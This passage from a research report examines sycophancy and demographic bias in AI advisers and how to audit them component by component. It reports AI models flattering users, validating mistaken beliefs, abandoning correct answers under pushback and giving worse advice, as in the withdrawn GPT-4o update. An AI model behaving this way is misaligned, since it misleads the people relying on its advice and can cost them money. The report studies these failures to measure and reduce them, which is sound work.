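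Raters might still be indirectly responsible. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already had preference training, so the new models could have picked up a tendency to agree from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule this out.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. Models trained only on raw text gave weight to a claim placed in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But those models mostly kept a correct answer when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." All the later versions gave in more often. In one model family, they gave in less often after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, while in another they gave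 in more often with each stage of training.

Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A claim changes the answer only if its push is at least as large as the lead of the model's own answer:

$$\text{push} \geq \ln\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}$$

If a model favours its answer by 73 to 27, the lead is about 1 in log-odds, and a claim that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards the other answer overturns it. If training raises the split to 98 to 2, the lead is about 3.9 and the same shift no longer changes the answer. The model now looks resistant, although the claim influences it as much as before.

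The result also depends on when the user gives an opinion. When the user included "I think the answer is X" with the question, naming a wrong option, the later versions adopted that option on 12 to 52 percent of the questions they could answer correctly. People usually reply to an adviser, and when the user made the same statement in a reply, the rate was 61 to 100 percent.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

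In April 2025, a change in training made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

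The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A modest change in weighting could be enough to make a model favor agreement. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 1 point above agreement, and user ratings score agreement 2 points above a correction. If user ratings have 20 percent of the weight and the primary reward has the rest, the correction leads by 0.4 points. If user ratings have 40 percent, agreement leads by 0.2. With β at 0.1, a model that initially agreed and corrected equally often would agree in 2 percent of answers under the first weighting and 88 percent under the second.

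Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations and trials with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to earn those ratings was likely to do well in them.

Thumbs-up ratings also come from the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophancy than using independent raters, because someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. OpenAI's account is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't test it, because the company changed several things at once and said only that each "may have played a part".

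### What agreement does to advice

Suppose a client has saved $100,000 and needs $80,000 of it for a house in two years. He says he is comfortable with risk because shares always recover quickly. An adviser that accepts that reasoning might put 80 percent of his money in shares. If shares fell by 40 percent and the rest held its value, he would have $68,000, $12,000 less than he needs. With only 20 percent in shares, he would have $92,000 after the same fall.

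The client was willing to take the risk but couldn't afford it, and the models in Ross and Lo's study largely didn't distinguish between the two. A rater who saw only the conversation might well prefer the agreeable answer, since the loss would come later and fall on someone else. The client might like it too. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that a sycophantic model misled novices who used it to solve problems.

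Tests in finance suggest that a user's profile can reduce a model's accuracy more than open disagreement does. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, gave eight models questions about company accounts. In one version they added a user profile with beliefs and preferences that conflicted with the right answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87 to 49 percent, Claude Opus 4.5's from 89 to 55 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83 to 24. Adding neutral information made little difference. When users directly disputed an answer, most models lost much less accuracy, and GPT-5.2 lost none.

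At most half of the models' answers mentioned the profile's influence. Some of the drop may come from following instructions more than from flattery, since a model can easily treat a stated preference as an instruction. Questions about company accounts also differ from requests for personal advice.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested models in a setting closer to a consultation and found little sycophancy. Seven models advised on legitimate, risky and fraudulent investments in 3,360 conversations. Half of the simulated investors asked for an honest assessment, and half were already enthusiastic. On a scale from 0 to 5, warnings about the frauds averaged 4.57 for investors who asked for an honest assessment and 4.64 for the enthusiastic ones. None of the models endorsed a fraud in its first answer, while 13 to 14 percent of human volunteers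 in the same role endorsed one.

When the investor pressed a second time, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. The human volunteers were members of the public, so the study doesn't show that the models are better than professional advisers.

The clearest frauds in this test promised mathematically impossible returns. Powdthavee suggests that safety training may override a model's tendency to please when the danger is that obvious. The man saving for a house has proposed nothing illegal or absurd, and a model could easily treat his confidence as a preference to respect.

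### Stereotypes that raters can see

Preference training can also reduce bias. In the experiments with retrieved documents, DPO on less biased replies lowered a Qwen model's stereotyping score even when it had no documents to read. In their critical commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) accept that this kind of training reduces overt bias but argue that it leaves covert bias in place. They cite a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs than speakers of Standard American English who had said the same thing.

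The design of the comparisons may explain part of this. A rater can reject an answer that says women are bad with money. But both answers in a comparison are for the same client, so a rater who reads that a woman should put 60 percent of her savings in stocks doesn't see that a man would be told 70 percent. Each answer looks sensible, and the ratings contain no direct evidence of the gap. To train the model to reduce the gap, developers would have to show raters answers to matched clients together or add a separate penalty for the difference.

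### Remedies and what they change

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who did not write the question | The comparisons | Preferences that most raters share |
| A separate reward for each group | The reward model | Mistakes common within a group |
| A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs | The reward | Sycophancy from earlier training |
| Preference matching | The training objective | Whatever the raters got wrong |
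| Less sycophantic examples | Supervised fine-tuning | Biases in the later rewards |
| Filtering the client's message | The prompt | The model itself |

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents preference training from increasing sycophancy. It replaces *r* with *r* − λ for any answer that endorses a false belief, where

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

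and *m₁* and *m₀* are the starting model's averages of *e*^(*r*/β) over agreeing answers and corrections. In the bond example λ is 0.2, and the trained model goes back to agreeing 30 percent of the time. It doesn't go lower, because the penalty only cancels what preference training added. In models like those that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the sycophancy would remain, so they recommend starting with the earlier training data. The penalty also requires software that can recognise both a false belief and a tactful endorsement of it.

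Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over different answers. In theory, a 60/40 split among raters then produces a 60/40 split in the advice, whichever answer the starting model was more likely to give. But they had to keep the usual penalty for text that was very unlikely under the starting model, or the training would have encouraged gibberish. With β at 1, their measure of the mismatch between Llama-2-7B and its reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57. The answers also became more than twice as long on average, and the text became somewhat less predictable, which they count as a loss of quality.

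An organisation that buys a finished model can't change its training, but it can filter the model's input. Zhao and colleagues had a second model remove biasing preferences from the prompt, which raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 49 to 67 percent, still well below the original 87. A filter suits a question about company accounts better than a personal consultation, because if it deletes a client's remark that bonds can't lose value, the adviser can't correct him.

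## How can an audit find which component causes a difference?

A component audit changes one part of an advisory system, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the advice gap changes. The auditor must therefore be able to see and replace the parts.

### Changing one part at a time

The auditor first runs the complete system on a fixed set of matched clients, such as 400 pairs who differ only in gender. The auditor records everything about this baseline run, including the search queries, the passages and their order, the full prompts, the model version, the decoding settings and the answers. In each later run, the auditor changes one part of the system and sends the same messages again.

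It makes sense to repeat the unchanged baseline at the end of the audit, because a company may update a hosted model partway through, and the auditor could mistake the effect of that update for the effect of the last change tested.

| Change | What a different gap identifies | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Give both clients the same passages | The part of the gap that comes from different documents | The passages suit both clients |
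| Use another retriever on the same collection | The difference between the two retrievers | The number and layout of passages stay the same |
| Turn retrieval off | The effect of having documents at all | A shorter prompt has no effect of its own |
| Replace the fine-tuned model with the model it was trained from | The effect of that training run | Both models can follow the same prompt |
| Change the temperature, or switch to greedy decoding | How far decoding widens or hides the gap | The provider applies the setting |

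Swapping one component for another measures only the difference between the two versions. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) combined several language models with two retrievers (BM25 and Contriever) and two document sources. The choice of retriever hardly affected fairness. The size of the language model mattered more, and adding retrieval often made small models less fair. Both retrievers could still be biased, because two retrievers that favour the same group would also give similar results. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, changing the documents had a clearer effect than changing the retriever.

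Turning retrieval off changes the length of the prompt as well as its content, so the auditor needs to control for length. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentFairBench* when they tested whether asking a model to reason step by step changed its treatment of different groups. They added a control instruction of almost the same length (107 characters against 101) that did not ask for reasoning. An auditor could similarly replace the retrieved passages with neutral text of equal length, although irrelevant passages can make some models decline to answer.

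An audit can sometimes find the component responsible by recording the skew at each stage. The political collection in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* was balanced, with a skew of 0, but the top passages retrieved from it had a skew of −0.12, a slight liberal lean. The search must have introduced that lean.

### Two parts that strengthen each other

Suppose an adviser recommends a smaller share in stocks to women than to matched men. The auditor measures the gap, in percentage points, with and without retrieval and with and without fine-tuning.

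| | No retrieval | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 4 | 11 |

Testing every combination in this way is called a factorial design. Adding retrieval to the base model widens the gap by 3 points, and fine-tuning the base model widens it by 2. If these effects simply added up, the complete system would have a gap of 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 points. The other 4 points are the interaction between the two parts:

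$$I = g_{RF} - g_R - g_F + g_0 = 11 - 5 - 4 + 2 = 4$$

Here *g₀* is the gap of the base model, and the subscripts *R* and *F* stand for retrieval and fine-tuning.

Testing one part at a time misleads here, even when the measurements are correct. The two parts together add 9 points to the base model's gap. An auditor who adds each part separately to the base model finds effects of 3 and 2, which leaves 4 points unexplained because neither test includes the interaction between the parts. An auditor who removes each part separately from the complete system finds effects of 7 and 6, which add up to 13 because both include the interaction.

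Such an interaction could arise if fine-tuning taught the model to follow its documents more closely. The same difference in documents adds 3 points to the base model's gap and 7 to the fine-tuned model's. In the linear retrieval model, fine-tuning would therefore have multiplied the sensitivity *s* by 7/3. A test of the fine-tuned model without documents could not reveal this increase.

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide a total among parts that interact. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses it to give credit to language models that work together, describes the calculation as assembling the group one member at a time. The share of part *i* is the average amount it adds when it joins, over all possible orders:

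$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[g(S \cup \{i\}) - g(S)\right]$$

where *n* is the number of parts and *S* runs over every set of parts that could already be in place. With two parts there are only two orders. If retrieval joins first, it adds 3 points and fine-tuning then adds 6. If fine-tuning joins first, it adds 2 and retrieval then adds 7. Retrieval's share is (3 + 7)/2 = 5 points and fine-tuning's is (6 + 2)/2 = 4. Together with the base model's 2, they make up the full 11.

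This is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes anything gets zero, and a part's share in several combined problems is the sum of its shares in each. That makes the rule reasonable for dividing responsibility, but the shares don't predict the effect of a repair. Retrieval's share is 5 points, yet turning retrieval off would narrow the gap by 7. An operator choosing a repair should look at the four measured gaps instead.

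Two components can also hide each other's effects. Suppose the retrieved documents alone would produce a gap of 10 points, fine-tuning alone would too, and both together still produce only 10. Removing either one then leaves the gap unchanged, so an auditor who tested only removals would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to it.

Greedy decoding can itself create interactions between components. Suppose the base model gives a woman cautious advice with a probability of 40 percent. The retrieved documents alone would raise this to about 47 percent, as would fine-tuning alone, and the two together would raise it to 55 percent. With greedy decoding, her advice changes only when both are present. An auditor who recorded the probabilities would see two effects of about 7 points that add up.

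### Different documents, or the same documents used differently?

If a gap appears when retrieval is on, the search may be returning different documents for women and men, or the model may be producing different advice for them from the same documents.

Measuring the search and classification stages separately doesn't show which one causes a difference in the output. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* added 21 demographic descriptions to texts that three small models had to classify as positive, negative or neutral. Up to a third of the final classifications changed, in addition to the changes at the search stage reported earlier. But those rates don't measure how many classifications changed because the retrieved documents changed.

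The auditor can save the documents retrieved for each client, then give the model both clients' questions with each set of documents. The table shows the recommended percentage in stocks for one matched pair in an invented example.

| | Documents retrieved for the man | Documents retrieved for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Man's question | 70 | 68 |
| Woman's question | 65 | 59 |

The ordinary system tells the man 70 percent and the woman 59 percent, a difference of 11 points. When the auditor uses the man's documents for both, 5 points remain, which must come from the model using the same evidence differently. Using the woman's own documents for her adds the other 6 points.

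Statisticians call this causal mediation analysis. According to *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), the natural indirect effect is the part of the effect that passes through an intermediate step (here, the documents), and the natural direct effect is the part that bypasses it. Researchers have also used the method inside language models to find the components responsible for gender bias.

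The split changes if the audit starts from the woman's documents. When the man and the woman both get her documents, their advice differs by 9 points. The change of documents then accounts for only 2 points, because her documents hardly affect the man's advice. An auditor should report both splits, or their averages of 7 points for different use of the documents and 4 for different documents.

*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) uses a related method to compare disparities in language models with those in real data, such as differences in income between men and women. Plečko separates the direct effects of group membership from indirect effects and from those due to background factors. He then replaces the real-world relationships with the model's, one at a time and in a fixed order. The changes from each step always add up to the total, but when the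 replacements interact, a different order would divide the total differently, as in the table.

Frozen documents can also create an artificial situation. If the woman's leaflet is addressed to women, the model may disregard it when advising a man, which could be why the leaflet moved his advice by only 2 points. The auditor can also give both clients a third set of documents, retrieved for the same question with no gender mentioned.

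Freezing the search results is harder when a system searches several times, because the model's reading of the first results affects what it searches for next. The auditor then has to save and replay the whole sequence. Morla and colleagues define the disparity at a component as the change in the result when the system is rerun with only the demographic signal entering that component changed. Their benchmark doesn't measure this for a pipeline. Each decision is a single call to a model, and they left out the retrieval condition.

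### Separating an effect from chance

The noise floor is how much the answers to identical requests differ by chance. Morla and colleagues measured it for four models that made hiring, lending and medical triage decisions about invented people. Each name they put on a profile suggested one of six combinations of race and gender. They sent most requests two or three times and collected 7,909 decisions in total.

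An earlier draft of their paper compared the range across the six groups (the highest score minus the lowest) with the difference between two repeats. The range was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this as evidence of substantial disparity. But six random numbers are usually further apart than two. With normally distributed noise and no group effect at all, the expected ratio is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_6]}{\mathbb{E}[R_2]} = \frac{2.534}{1.128} \approx 2.25$$

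where *Rₖ* is the range of *k* scores. Almost all of the apparent disparity came from this mismatch.

The corrected noise floor is the range that six scores would have if they differed only as much as the repeats do. In the old comparison, 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and instructions were above the noise floor. In the new one, 10 were. Morla and colleagues attribute those 10 to near-deterministic answers, which bring the floor close to zero and inflate the ratio.

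Comparing two groups avoids the factor of 2.25, but a similar error can arise if the auditor ignores the direction of the differences. Choukhmane and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.5 points for stock recommendations, so two answers to an identical request would differ by about 7.3 points on average. The auditor therefore needs to compare the average absolute difference between matched women and men with 7.3 points, not zero. The advice gap keeps the direction of each difference, so chance differences tend to cancel.

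A small gap can be real even when it is well within the noise of a single answer. Morla and colleagues also shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times to test whether the same groups consistently scored lower. Four of 34 combinations showed a consistent pattern after correction for multiple testing, although their ranges stayed within the noise floor. All four were in hiring, and names suggesting White men scored lowest in each, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100.

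The three hosted models, all from Anthropic, often gave different scores when the same request was repeated. Fable gave the same score to 55.6 percent of repeated requests, Sonnet to 45.1 percent and Haiku to 34.8 percent. The fourth model, an open version of Llama that the researchers ran at temperature 0, gave the same score 97.3 percent of the time.

The researchers could not set or see the temperature of the hosted models, so they estimated it by running Llama at six temperatures. Llama's rate of identical scores fell from 98 percent at temperature 0 to 41 percent at 0.6 and 27 percent at 1. On that scale, the hosted models' rates corresponded to temperatures of about 0.47, 0.56 and 0.85. These estimates are rough because they assume that the hosted models respond to temperature as Llama does, and they may not. The hosted models' rates of identical scores don't depend on that assumption,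 and they are low enough to make a single answer a poor measurement.

An audit still needs replicates at temperature 0. In one check on a locally run model, three identical requests at temperature 0 produced two different decisions. A computer that processes several requests together can round numbers slightly differently each time, which is sometimes enough to change the most probable token.

Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can also change what the auditor is measuring. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's probability of answering true-or-false questions correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1. The model's average score is 67 percent at temperature 1 and 75 percent at temperature 0. Miller recommends using the model's token probabilities directly where possible, which removes the sampling noise. If the advice is a single token,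 an auditor can also use those probabilities to calculate the gap at any temperature without asking the model again.

### How many clients an audit needs

Suppose the advice is yes or no, and an auditor wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points near 50 percent, such as 47.5 against 52.5. If every answer comes from a different client, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

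The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

An audit usually needs fewer clients if it uses matched pairs, because a man and a woman in the same circumstances tend to get the same answer. If 15 percent of the pairs receive different answers, about 460 pairs are enough to detect the same 5-point gap.

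Replicates don't replace distinct clients. If an auditor collected 1,570 answers for each group by asking about ten clients 157 times each, the result would be precise for those ten clients and say little about anyone else. Miller gives a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty. For a matched-pair test in which both answers are equally noisy, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\left(\omega^2 + 2\sigma^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

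where *n* is the number of pairs, δ the gap to detect, and *K* the number of times the auditor sends each request. The two *z* values are the 1.96 and 0.84 used above. The chance variation in a single answer is σ, and ω is how much the true gap varies from one pair of clients to the next. More replicates reduce only the σ term.

For illustration, let σ be 6.5 points and ω 10 points. The table shows three ways to spend 500 answers.

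| Matched pairs | Replicates of each request | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 5 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 25 | 3.2 points |

Morla and colleagues seem to advise the opposite, preferring 36 profiles with three replicates to 50 profiles with two. They calculate that the two designs are equally likely to detect a moderate effect, but they assume that a name shifts the score by the same amount on every profile, which makes ω zero. In that case only the total number of answers matters, and the third replicate gives a better estimate of the noise floor. The assumption may not hold for advice. Under greedy decoding, for example, the whole gap can come from the few clients for whom the model gives two answers nearly equal probability.

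Some replication is still useful when answers are very noisy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that random variation in the answers usually exceeded variation between questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. An auditor could run a small pilot with several replicates to find out which source of variation is larger.

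Ten rewordings of one client's question provide less evidence than questions from ten clients, because answers to related questions tend to vary together. When Miller allowed for this in a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

Interactions take the most data to estimate, because each one is calculated from four measured gaps. If the errors are independent and each gap in the retrieval and fine-tuning example has a standard error of 1 point, the interaction has a standard error of 2 points. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.1 to 7.9, so an auditor could barely rule out that the effects of the two components add up with no interaction. The Shapley shares are more certain, with a standard error of 1 point each.

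When yes-or-no advice is "yes" about half the time, detecting an interaction of 5 percentage points would take about 6,280 independent answers per group in each of the four versions, or roughly 50,000 in all. Using the same matched clients in every version can reduce this number considerably. Comparisons that involve fine-tuning also need several training runs.

### When a model scores the advice

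Auditors often use another language model to score the advice, and that model's biases can be mistaken for the adviser's.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2024), in *PRISM*, had 21 models write essays about political statements and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate how far each essay agreed with its statement. The ratings matched human judgements on 88.6 percent of a sample. *PRISM* acknowledges that GPT-3.5 Turbo may have biases of its own. High agreement doesn't rule that out, because the errors in the remaining 11.4 percent could mostly be in the same direction.

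Newer judges are less biased, but not free of bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including gender, race and answer length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.2 for overall susceptibility, compared with 35.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it still scored 10.3 for gender and 12.7 for race. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers reversed a small Qwen model's verdict 32 percent of the time and stronger models' verdicts 12 to 15 percent.

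*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that language-model judges favour their own writing and give lower scores to text in languages with little training data. Auditors who used such a judge could conclude that speakers of those languages get worse advice even when the advice is equally good.

A constant bias in the judge does less damage to a component audit than to an output audit. Suppose a judge reads "a balanced mix" as 60 percent in stocks when the client is a man and 55 when she is a woman. If every version of the system uses that phrase, every measured gap is too large by 5 points, but the differences between versions are correct. If only the fine-tuned model uses it, the judge's 5-point error looks like an effect of fine-tuning.

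The simplest remedy is to require the adviser to state a number. If that would change the advice too much, the auditor can remove the client's gender from the text before the judge reads it. The auditor can also run a matched-pair test on the judge by giving it the same advice twice, labelled once as meant for a man and once as meant for a woman.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that predicting a jury's accuracy as if similar judges erred independently typically gave a result that was off by 8 to 9 percentage points. Allowing for shared mistakes reduced the error to less than 1 point.

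*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead corrects a judge's confidence afterwards, across many groups of answers at once. The correction reduced errors even for groups the researchers had not specified, and made the judge more accurate. The researchers tested it on choosing the better of two answers, so it is unclear how well it would work for advice to matched clients.

### Can the parts be separated at all?

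Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that most audits either examine a model or component in isolation or treat the finished application as a black box. Both approaches can miss what they call the component cascade, in which each part's output changes what the next part does.

In one example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate service classifies the combined text as a crisis. The language model responds as if to a crisis, and the system files a formal report. Each part may have worked as its makers intended, but together they turned a remark about a stressful day into a workplace case.

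Neumann and Singh argue that it may be impossible to isolate the component that causes a bias. They borrow a comparison with food, in which an ingredient can be picked out of a salad but not out of a blended soup. The soup may even taste bad because of a combination of ingredients that are fine separately. Their paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't measure how often components combine to cause bias in this way. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation by Madigan and colleagues in which several AI agents assessed people's credit, and bias emerged that no single agent could account for.

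*Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) makes a similar point about its own system, in which eight agents work in sequence to improve a user's prompt. The study had useful records for only three of the agents and did not establish what the system would have produced without the other five. According to the paper, the effects of a pipeline's stages are hard to separate cleanly if the stages behave randomly and developers have tuned them together to produce one result.

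This objection is strong against testing a retriever and a model separately and adding up the results, but weaker against a factorial audit, which changes the parts inside the working system and measures how they interact. The remaining question is how often these interactions are large enough to matter.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports the most complete experiment of this kind, though it measured performance, not bias. The experiment tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language model: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On questions that required combining several facts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five additions. Adding self-reflection to tools lowered this model's score by 0.072 in one run and raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score by the same amount. An auditor therefore can't assume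 that a component will have the same effect in another model.

A simple equation that added up five separate effects explained 92 percent of the variation across the 32 combinations. Including interactions between pairs of effects made its predictions for left-out combinations worse. Liu concludes that developers can largely assess the additions independently. That may be too optimistic. Average scores were 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without, so tools alone probably account for much of the 92 percent. The equation could fit well overall and still miss interactions among the smaller effects, which matters because most differences in advice between women and men are small.

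A factorial audit is limited by the number of versions it needs, which doubles with each added part. Five parts need 32 versions and ten need 1,024. An auditor can start by grouping parts, for instance by treating the retriever and reranker as one, and separate them only if the group matters.

Joint tuning is harder to deal with. If a developer trained a model to use one retriever's output, replacing that retriever may produce a gap simply because the model and the new retriever don't fit together. Retraining the model to suit the new retriever would remove the mismatch but change both components, so the auditor could attribute the gap only to the pair.

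## What access, records and legal duties would such audits need?

An auditor needs the operator's help to freeze an adviser's documents or swap its model. How much help the auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to find out.

### What each level of access can establish

The three hypothetical systems compared earlier had the same ten-point gap, caused by different retrieved documents in the first, greedy decoding in the second and old advice in the fine-tuning data in the third. An auditor could identify the first system from retrieval logs, because it was the only one that retrieved different passages for the two clients. Token probabilities could identify the second, because the answers 60 and 70 percent were nearly tied there but split 90/10 in the other two systems.

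An auditor with both kinds of record could therefore trace the third gap to the model or its instructions. To attribute the gap to fine-tuning, the auditor would need to test the model as it was before that training.

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The size of the gap in the present configuration | Which part causes it |
| Retrieval logs | Whether clients get different documents, or a different order | Whether the documents changed the advice |
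| Token probabilities | How far decoding widens or hides the gap | Why the probabilities differ |
| Base and fine-tuned models | How much the training changed the gap | Which examples were responsible |
| Training data | Whether past advice contains the same pattern | Whether the model learned it from there |

For the base model, auditors usually cannot get what the last row lists, because major developers keep the sources of their training data secret, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*. They argue that a record of where data came from would help separate bias inherited from the data from bias that the training procedure adds. It is more realistic to ask a bank for its own fine-tuning files.

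Hohensinner and colleagues also describe grey zones around the model, such as software that rewrites a prompt before it reaches the model or filters the answer. An auditor who had the model's weights but not this software would test a different system from the one clients use.

### What to record for each request

To replay a request later, an operator would need to keep:

- the client's message, the standing instructions and the final prompt, including anything that software added or removed
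- the search query, and the identifier, version, score and rank of each document before and after reranking
- the versions of the embedder, the document collection, the model and any fine-tuned adapter, and the company that ran the model
- the decoding settings that the operator requested and, if the provider reports them, the settings it applied
- any drafts that the system compared, with their scores
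- the probabilities of the main alternatives where the advice is decided, if the provider supplies them
- the original answer, any later edits and the name of anyone who approved it

A document's title is not enough to identify the text that was retrieved, because someone may later rewrite the document. Operators can store a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. The hash can confirm that a saved copy is the original, but it can't recreate a lost one, so operators have to keep the old versions too.

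Storage is a minor obstacle. If an adviser answers 10,000 questions a day and reads five 3,000-byte passages for each, saving every passage in full would take 150 megabytes a day, or about 27 gigabytes over six months. Saving each version of a passage once and logging only its identifier each time the adviser reads it would take far less.

The log has to record what the system actually did, since that may differ from its design. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited a companion chatbot that they had built and run for a month with nine colleagues. Two of its three memory layers were supposed to strengthen an observation each time it recurred, but neither ever did, because the software compared observations by splitting them at spaces, which the Japanese text didn't contain. In one of those two layers, the system had discarded 73.6 percent of its observations about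 users.

The users could not have detected the fault. They rated the chatbot's memory at or above the middle of the scale, perhaps because the third layer worked. Ikeda and Ishikawa found the fault only by reading the logs and the source code. The study has few participants and doesn't concern bias, but a reranker that an operator installed to balance documents could also fail without users noticing.

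The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* already recommends keeping records like these. It rates public-facing applications as high risk and moves them up one level if they produce open-ended text. A chatbot that gives the public retirement advice would therefore reach the top level, "critical", which calls for a complete audit trail and a monthly external audit. The guidance also recommends that operators document who approved each bias threshold and why.

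*Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, recommends keeping enough evidence to audit the whole workflow, including the parts done by people. It is not binding law.

### Is the tested model the one that answers clients?

Many companies reach a model through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to various providers. The gateway may send some of them to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, write the resulting mixture of answers as

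$$Q_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R$$

where *P* is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, *R* that of the substitute, and ε the share of requests diverted. An advice gap mixes in the same way if the diversion doesn't depend on the client. If the advertised model has a gap of −1 point and the substitute −11, diverting 30 percent of requests gives clients an average gap of −4. An auditor who tested the advertised model directly would report −1.

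Their method, IRIS, detects substitution by asking for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at randomness in characteristic ways, as GPT-4o's fondness for the digit 7 showed. IRIS first learns how often the real model and the substitute produce strings that are unusual for the real one. If those rates are α and *q*, and a share *f* of the gateway's strings are unusual, the estimate is

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}$$

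If the rates are 5 and 65 percent and the observed share is 23 percent, the estimate is (0.23 − 0.05)/(0.65 − 0.05), or 30 percent. In tests on commercial models distinct enough to tell apart, IRIS detected a diversion of that size 85 percent of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of cases.

It also compared providers that offered nominally the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. The researchers attribute these differences to how providers round the model's numbers and to their low-level software, so a flag doesn't prove fraud. Whether fraud caused the difference matters less for a bias audit, because different rounding alone can sometimes change the advice.

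The problem appears to be common among unofficial resellers. IRIS cites a study in which about 45.8 percent of the connections tested failed a check of the model's identity. IRIS itself doesn't look for changes in temperature or other decoding settings, on the grounds that a gateway gains no money from them. It also cites work showing that someone can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. An auditor would do better to test through the same gateway and account that serve real clients, and to repeat the identity check during the audit.

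### Which advice the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. Annex III of the Act, which lists most of these uses, also covers emergency triage of patients and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It doesn't cover insurance systems used only for managing claims or designing products, according to the law firm William Fry's account of the Commission's draft guidelines.

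The list does not include ordinary investment advice, so the retirement adviser in the opening example would probably not be high-risk, however large its advice gap. A system that used similar data to assess the same clients for loans would be high-risk. Medical software can also become high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't affect classification under the draft guidelines, so an operator can't avoid the category by having an employee approve each answer. Systems that don't materially influence a decision are exempt, and ADVANT Nctm, another law firm, gives document classification as an example. A bank might claim this exemption for a search tool that only finds papers for a loan officer. The experiments on retrieval make that argument weak if the tool also picks which evidence a model reads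 before it recommends a decision. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products, partly because technical standards were lacking. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one standard that would give companies a presumption of compliance, on quality management.

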